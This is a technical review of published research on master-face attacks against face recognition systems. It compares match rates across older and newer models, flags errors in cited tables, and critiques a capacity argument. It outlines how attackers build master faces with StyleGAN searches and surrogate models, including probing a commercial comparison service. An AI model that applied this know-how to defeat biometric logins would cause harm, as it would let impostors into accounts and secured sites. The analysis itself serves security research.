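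Which model to test also depends on who can choose the target. Suppose an attacker can try any of ten companies, nine using the newer model from the invented example and one using the older model. If each company rejects 2% of genuine users, the average success rate is 1.8%, but an attacker who finds the company with the older model succeeds 17% of the time, so the weakest deployed model matters most. With a privacy tool, the search company chooses the model, so researchers should test the tool on the most resistant model available, including one trained against the tool. A border agency needs results for both its current model and any planned replacement, because an update that speeds up the queue may not stop morphs.

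The table shows how testing only on an outdated model is likely to distort the result for each type of attack.

| Attack type | Likely error | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with an altered photograph | Overstates the risk to updated systems that use stricter thresholds | Score calculation and NIST's accuracy figures, but no attack test that isolates the model's age | Low to moderate |
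| Fawkes and LowKey | Overstates the protection | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found failures on unfamiliar and retrained models, using two collections | High |
| Later privacy tools | Probably overstates the protection | Altered photographs stay fixed while models improve; Parlayıcı and colleagues found lower protection with realistic image preparation, which doesn't measure the effect of model age | Low to moderate |
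| Morphed photographs | Understates the risk if the old model is weak; little change among leading developers' recent models | NIST evaluations show the general pattern, with exceptions; academic tests are mixed | Moderate |
| Faces rebuilt from embeddings | Unknown | Papers from 2017 to 2025 describe working attacks, but better generators confuse comparisons between them | Low |

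## Master faces: one claim tested on old and new models

Master faces have caused the sharpest disagreement about old and new recognition models. In 2021, nine master faces matched 44 to 64% of the people in LFW. In 2022, researchers found that published master faces did no better than chance on newer models, but in 2026 a new attack beat chance again, even on Amazon's service. Much of the conflict arises because researchers built the attacks for different models.

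### The first master faces

*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020) reported the first master faces. The researchers used StyleGAN to generate portraits and a search program to gradually make them more similar to a whole collection of faces. A recognition network trained on CASIA-WebFace matched the result to 30 to 35% of the people in two LFW test sets. The researchers set the threshold so that false matches and false non-matches were equally common, which is much looser than a bank would choose.

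A year later, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) tested more combinations of networks and collections and reported the match rate of ordinary impostors beside each result. The table shows the results for two of its master faces on one of the LFW test sets.

| Target network | Trained on | Ordinary impostors | Master face built on Inception-ResNet (CASIA-WebFace) | Master face built on DR-GAN |
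|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | CASIA-WebFace | 3.3% | 34.7% (white-box) | 19.7% |
| DR-GAN | CASIA-WebFace and Multi-PIE | 3.7% | 8.1% | 33.3% (white-box) |
| Inception-ResNet | MS-Celeb | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| FaceNet | MS-Celeb | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| ArcFace | MS-Celeb | 12.3% | 13.6% | 26.3% |

Transfer was clearest between the two networks that shared training photographs, although their architectures differ. Little transferred between two Inception-ResNet networks trained on different photographs. The match rates rise in steps of about 0.2 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 470 people, so a rate of 1.1% is only about five matches. On the other LFW test set, the first master face matched fewer people than ordinary impostors did with both FaceNet and the Inception-ResNet trained on MS-Celeb.

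The 26.3% in the ArcFace row is poor evidence that master faces work on ArcFace, because the 12% rate of accepted impostors suggests a fault in the set-up, perhaps in image preparation. The three ArcFace networks that Wu and colleagues trained scored about 99.8% on LFW, so ArcFace should accept well under 1% of impostors there at a threshold with equal error rates.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more people than ordinary impostors did, however small the difference. Master faces built on one network and one collection succeeded by this rule in 23 of 100 tests on other networks. An ordinary photograph picked at random would also beat the average in some of those tests, so the count alone doesn't show that master faces transfer. The larger gains, such as a match rate of 19.7% against 3.3% for ordinary impostors, are much better evidence.

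The researchers also held printed and on-screen copies of two master faces up to cameras. The copies generally still matched, but the tested networks had no software for detecting that a face was printed or shown on a screen.

The paper proposes that master faces exist because embeddings crowd together in some regions. An image whose embedding lands in a crowded region matches many people. Several of the master faces looked like children or old men. Both groups are rare in the training collections, and a network trained on few such faces may separate them poorly.

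### Nine faces for half of LFW

Shmelkin and colleagues improved the search and applied it to dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace. They first built single master faces from 4,038 people in LFW and tested them on the other 1,711. They then built sets of nine, choosing each new face to match people the earlier ones did not match.

| Model | Best face from a random search, held-out people | One master face, held-out people | Nine master faces, all 5,749 people |
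|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 4.7% | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | 6.8% | 17.6% | 44.2% |

The nine-face results were not tested on held-out people, because the search used all 5,749 people. This probably made little difference for these models, since the single master faces matched held-out people at nearly the same rate as the people used to build them, with a gap of at most 0.9 points.

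The random search tried as many generated portraits as the main search, 26,400 per run, and kept the best one. It is therefore a useful comparison, but it doesn't show how many people a typical face matches by chance. On FaceNet and SphereFace, at a nominal FMR of 0.1%, the best random face matched 68 to 99 times as many people as that rate predicts. This suggests that some faces are far better impostors than the average stranger, even without optimisation. But the paper doesn't report how many people an average generated face matched, so readers can't check whether the real FMR on LFW was close to 0.1%.

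For dlib, the researchers used the software's recommended threshold instead of setting an FMR. Dlib's reported accuracy of 99.38% on LFW means about 37 errors in 6,000 pairs. If that accuracy applies at the recommended threshold, at most 37 of the 3,000 impostor pairs matched, an FMR of at most about 1.2%. Nine ordinary strangers would then match at most 11% of people, so the 63.9% is still far above chance.

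The paper concludes that face-based authentication is "extremely vulnerable". Its evidence comes from attacks on three models, and in each case the researchers knew which model they were attacking. They never claimed that a master face built for one model would work on another, as Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their critique.

*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) recreated the FaceNet test with the same threshold and 5,749 people. It reports higher coverage than 43.8% from nine images, and its attack also lets the attacker choose whose face they resemble. The original figure was therefore not the most an attacker could achieve on FaceNet, but this comparison provides no evidence about newer models.

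### The published faces on newer models

Terhörst and colleagues tested the master faces printed in the papers by Nguyen's and Shmelkin's groups on six newer models: ArcFace, CurricularFace, MagFace, QMagFace and two versions of ElasticFace. At an FMR of 0.1%, the average master face matched 0.01% to 0.31% of the people in a collection. The table gives the range across the six models for the master faces from Shmelkin's group.

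| Collection | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 0.18–0.21% | 0.21–0.31% | 0.01–0.04% |
| LFW | 0.21–0.48% | 0.03–0.07% | 0.02% |
| ColorFERET | 0.73–0.77% | 0.16–0.20% | 0.05–0.12% |

Comparing these results directly with the 17 to 22% from 2021 exaggerates the drop, because the older figures are for the best single face on each model and the newer ones are averages over many faces. Dividing the nine-face coverage by nine gives a fairer comparison. The average face in the 2021 sets matched at least 4.9% of people on FaceNet and SphereFace and at least 7.1% on dlib. On LFW, that is at least 70 times the coverage on the newer models.

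Sampling error can't explain such a gap, because with 1,711 people the 95% margin of error on a match rate of 17 to 22% is about ±2 percentage points. A different random start for the search would also have made little difference by comparison, since the unguided search alone reached 4.7 to 9.9%.

The Adience row contains an error, because identity coverage for all six models is higher at an FMR of 0.1% than at 1%. For ArcFace, it rises from 0.19% at the looser threshold to 0.23% at the stricter one. Coverage can't rise as the threshold tightens, since everyone who matches at a strict threshold also matches at a looser one. The paper's highest figure at an FMR of 0.1%, 0.31%, is one of the affected values, so either it or the corresponding figure at 1% must be wrong. Without the Adience results for Shmelkin's faces, the highest value at 0.1% would be 0.20%, so the error doesn't affect the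 conclusion.

The results at the loosest threshold look wrong too. At an FMR of 10%, Shmelkin's faces matched 8.53% of LFW images on one ElasticFace network but only 1.04% of LFW people. That is about 1,130 images of 60 people, or 19 images per person, in a collection where 71% of people have only one image. This is possible only if nearly all the matches were to the most photographed celebrities. The faces from Nguyen's group matched similar shares of images (5.59%) and people (5.40%).

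A more serious weakness is the lack of a positive control. The researchers copied the master faces from the preprints, and these copies may have been smaller or more compressed than the originals. They could have checked the copies on FaceNet or dlib, where the faces should still have matched many people, but they report no such test. This leaves slight doubt about why the faces failed completely on six models, although it would be surprising if poor copies were the only reason.

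The paper concludes that the tested models show no significant vulnerability to master faces if the attacker has not optimised them on the deployed system. Some descriptions of the paper make this conclusion sound broader. Rebuilding the attack for the newer models would test the remaining case, in which the attacker has optimised the faces on the deployed system.

### Rebuilding the attack for newer models

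Friedlander and colleagues, the same three researchers as in 2021, built new master faces for MagFace and the two versions of ElasticFace. Sets of nine matched 6.4 to 8.6% of LFW at an FMR of about 0.1%, a small fraction of the share matched on the older models but seven to ten times the 0.9% expected from nine strangers' faces. They now called face authentication "vulnerable" instead of "extremely vulnerable".

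These LFW results again lack a held-out test, which matters this time. The researchers did hold people out on RFW. The table adds the chance level for nine independent attempts, calculated from their reported error rates.

| Model | People used to build the faces | Held-out people | Nine strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 84.2% | 84.8% | About 31% |
| FaceNet | 72.6% | 70.0% | About 31% |
| SphereFace | 73.3% | 70.0% | About 31% |
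| MagFace | 22.6% | 14.7% | About 3.5% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 13.2% | 6.2% | About 2.7% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 14.9% | 6.9% | About 2.7% |

The chance levels are high because the thresholds on RFW make false matches and false non-matches equally common. Coverage is therefore only a little over twice chance for both ElasticFace-Arc (6.2%) and FaceNet (70%), although these percentages alone make FaceNet look eleven times as vulnerable.

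On the older models, the attack works about as well on held-out people as on those used to build it, but it loses more than half its coverage on the two ElasticFace networks. If the LFW results for the newer models fell by the same proportion, nine faces would match about 3 to 6% of held-out LFW people, which would still be three to six times chance. This estimate is rough because the thresholds and collections differ.

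So there was evidence in 2022 that master faces could do better than chance on newer models if the attacker used the target model to build them. Paik and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper by Friedlander and colleagues among those showing that master faces worked only on outdated systems. That description is fair for an attacker who doesn't have the target model, and Friedlander and colleagues themselves describe transfer between models as limited.

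### Beating chance again

Paik and colleagues first search the embeddings for the crowded regions, then generate face images to match them. They assume that the attacker can buy access to the commercial comparison service that a target company uses for its login. By comparing their own pictures on that service, the attacker can learn enough about the model to fit the master faces to it, without access to the company's system or its customers' photographs.

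The table shows how many LFW photographs ten master faces matched at an FMR of 0.1%. For the "surrogate only" column, the researchers built the faces using a different ArcFace network, trained on Glint360K, and used no information from the target model.

| Target | Random faces | Surrogate only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 1.04% | 3.34% | 4.74% |
| ArcFace (trained on WebFace4M) | 0.99% | 4.27% | 4.73% |
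| AdaFace (a transformer trained on WebFace12M) | 0.93% | 2.66% | 2.84% |
| Amazon's comparison service | 0.98% | 1.25% | 2.22% |

Here, the full attack succeeds two to five times as often as random faces. The often-quoted 9.5-fold gain, also on ElasticFace, was measured at a much stricter threshold and is probably based on about six photographs.

The middle column may matter more for the wider dispute. On the three open networks, master faces built on another network beat chance by a factor of three to four. On ArcFace and AdaFace, master faces built on the surrogate alone achieved about nine tenths of the full attack's gain over chance. This contradicts the broader belief that master faces don't transfer between modern models, but not the findings of Terhörst and colleagues, who tested only faces built on older models.

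The information from the service made a large difference with Amazon's service. The surrogate achieved only about a fifth of the gain there, and with five faces instead of ten, it did slightly worse on LFW than random faces.

The pattern is less consistent across all 72 combinations of target, collection, threshold and number of attempts. The surrogate-only result lies between chance and the full attack in 50 combinations, above the full attack in 15 and below chance in seven. Many of the exceptions come from strict thresholds, where the result depends on a few photographs. But with 30 attempts on LFW, the surrogate-only attack did slightly better than the full attack on AdaFace at every threshold, including 7.46% against 7.24% at the loosest. Fitting the faces to that network gained little or nothing.

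The five-face results probably understate what a surrogate can do. In the white-box test on the Glint360K network, five faces matched 1.93% of LFW and ten matched 5.06%. If those ten are split into two groups of five, at least one group must match at least 2.53% of LFW, half the total for all ten. A better set of five faces therefore existed, although the attacker would have needed other photographs to identify it.

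The people in these tests were not fully held out from the data used to build the attack. The researchers built it with one picture of each of 93,431 people from MS1MV3. They didn't remove people who also appear in LFW, and the closely related MS1MV2 contains about 2,000 of them. But that overlap would be only about 2% of the faces used, so the attack can't have fitted these people as closely as earlier attacks fitted LFW.

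A company that keeps the similarity threshold in Amazon's documentation, 80 out of 100, faces a smaller risk than the paper's main Amazon results suggest. Parlayıcı and colleagues used this documented value. The researchers compared pictures of 8,192 people and found that thresholds of 22.9, 45.0 and 68.7 gave FMRs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. At 68.7, 30 master faces matched 0.11% of LFW and 0.15% of CASIA-WebFace, and raising the threshold to 80 could only lower these shares.

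The attack on Amazon cost about $100 in fees. To save money, the researchers left out a refinement that had helped on the open networks, so a better-funded attacker might do better. But all the tests used digital images, while an attacker at a real login might have to get past a camera and software that checks for a live face. The researchers suggest that services could add random noise to their similarity scores, but they didn't test this defence.

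### Separating the causes

Terhörst and colleagues used newer models and more varied collections than the 2021 tests did, and the attack's surrogate no longer matched its target. Because they made these changes together, the table collects results on LFW at a nominal FMR of about 0.1%, so that some of the changes can be examined separately.

| Test | Source | Faces | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, white-box | Shmelkin and colleagues | 9 | 43.8–63.9% |
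| Newer model, white-box | Friedlander and colleagues | 9 | 6.4–8.6% |
| Newer model, white-box | Paik and colleagues | 10 | 5.1% |
| Built on a newer model, tested on other newer models | Paik and colleagues | 10 | 1.2–4.3% |
| Built on older models, tested on newer ones | Terhörst and colleagues | 9 | At most 0.3–0.6% |
| Strangers, by the chance formula | | 9 | 0.9% |

The fifth row is nine times the average coverage of one of Shmelkin's faces, which is the most that nine such faces could match together. The first two rows and the fifth count people, while Paik and colleagues count photographs.

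In both of the first two rows, the attacker has the target model and the face photographs come from LFW. The second row uses newer recognition models and a newer version of StyleGAN to generate the master faces, and its coverage is five to ten times lower. The newer StyleGAN should, if anything, have helped the attack, so most of the drop is probably due to the recognition models, though these differ from the older ones in architecture, training method and training photographs.

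A mismatched surrogate weakens the attack less when both models are newer. The match rate falls from 5.1% on the Glint360K network to between 2.7% and 4.3% on other open networks, and to 1.2% on Amazon's service. But faces built on older models stop working entirely on newer ones, probably because older and newer models have different weak spots and not simply because the surrogate and target differ.

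One possible explanation is that well-trained models crowd their embeddings in similar regions. They should do so if they place the same faces at similar distances from one another, an observation that Paik and colleagues rely on. The older master faces often looked elderly or very young, and may have worked because older models had weaknesses with those groups that newer models no longer have. No one in this dispute has tested this explanation directly.

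The effect of the collection is harder to isolate. Terhörst and colleagues argue that it can't explain the failure, because the master faces did no better on LFW than elsewhere, even though many were built from LFW. But if an attack fails completely on a model, familiar faces can't make a visible difference. The 2021 results from Nguyen and colleagues show that the collection can matter when the tested model matches the one used to make the master face. A face built from LFW matched 30 to 35% of people in LFW and 37.5% in IJB-A, but at most 2.4% in MOBIO, a collection of mobile-device pictures. The ordinary impostor rates were about 2 to 3% on LFW and MOBIO and 10.1% on IJB-A. The MOBIO test sets are tiny, with 58 people in one of them, but large enough to distinguish 30% from zero.

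The thresholds may differ as well. Terhörst and colleagues give an embedding distance of 1.18, equivalent to a cosine of 0.30, as the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. For the same FMR, Paik and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.18 on ElasticFace, and even their threshold for an FMR of 0.001% was only 0.29. If the 2022 tests used a threshold of 0.30 on LFW, the actual FMR could have been far below 0.1%, and the master faces might not have done worse than strangers.

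In plots from the 2022 study, however, the scores of master faces closely resemble those of ordinary impostors. This suggests that ordinary scores were also higher in that study, perhaps because of image preparation or harder impostor pairs. But such plots show the extreme end of the scores poorly, and only that end matters at a strict threshold. Running a sample of ordinary faces through the same test would have settled the question.

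A small experiment could separate the main causes. Researchers would build one set of master faces on FaceNet and one on ElasticFace, using the same people, and then test both sets on both models with a separate group of people. Random faces would give the chance level for each model. The papers so far cover three of the four combinations, but they use different people and thresholds. None tests master faces built on a new model against an old one, which would matter to an operator who has not updated their model.

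### The capacity argument

Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces would stop working on a perfect recognition model, however the attacker built them. They treat each person's embedding as a point on a sphere of radius one. Two points match if the distance between them is at most r. A perfect model would place any two people's points more than r apart.

The capacity N is the largest number of people that fit on the sphere under this rule. The maximum coverage N̄ is the largest number of those people who can lie within r of a single master face. The best possible master face then matches a share of

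η = N̄ / N

With r = 0.4, the paper gives a share of 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. The share falls because extra dimensions add more room on the whole sphere than around any one point.

Finding the best arrangement of points takes too much computation in high dimensions, so the researchers solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions, fitted formulas to the results and extrapolated to 128 and 512. Their formula for capacity in d dimensions is

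N = exp[d(0.993 − 0.436r) + 3.701 − 3.706r]

At r = 1.18 and 512 dimensions, this gives about 10^106 people. Their other formula gives a maximum coverage of about 4.5 million, so the share matched by the best master face would be effectively zero.

These capacity estimates are unreliable. In three dimensions, the formula gives about two people at r = 1.18. But the six points where three perpendicular axes meet the sphere are at least 1.41 apart, so at least six people fit. The formula is wrong by a factor of three in a case the researchers could solve, so its error at 512 dimensions may be enormous. They warn readers to use the extrapolation only for a rough idea of the magnitude.

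A more basic problem is that the argument assumes perfect separation, with every two people more than r apart. No stranger would then ever match and the FMR would be zero, but the researchers chose r = 1.18 because real models accept one impostor pair in 1,000 at that distance. Even embeddings pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions would be that close only about once in a trillion pairs, so real embeddings are far more crowded than the argument assumes.

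The share η is also calculated over all the places on the sphere where a person's embedding could be, but an attacker's success depends on where the enrolled people's embeddings are. Suppose a model could separate a billion people, and an employer has enrolled 1,000 staff for door access, 50 of whom have embeddings within r of one point. A master face at that point would match only 50 of the billion possible identities, but 5% of the staff.

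Paik and colleagues exploit this unevenness, and their gains over chance on all four models show that it still exists. Friedlander and colleagues found further evidence of it by searching for the best nine points among the embeddings of RFW faces, without generating images. On ElasticFace-Arc, these points matched 23% of people, compared with at most 14.4% for nine actual images. The difficulty of generating a face with the right embedding partly protected this model.

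The capacity argument may still be right about the direction of change. On dlib, the same search for nine points matched 99% of people, although at a much looser threshold. Among the open networks that Paik and colleagues attacked, AdaFace had the most training images and gave the smallest gain. Ten faces did about three times better than chance on AdaFace, and more than four and a half times better on the other two. This fits the prediction that better separation makes master faces less effective, but with only one network of each kind, the difference could also come from the architecture or the training method.
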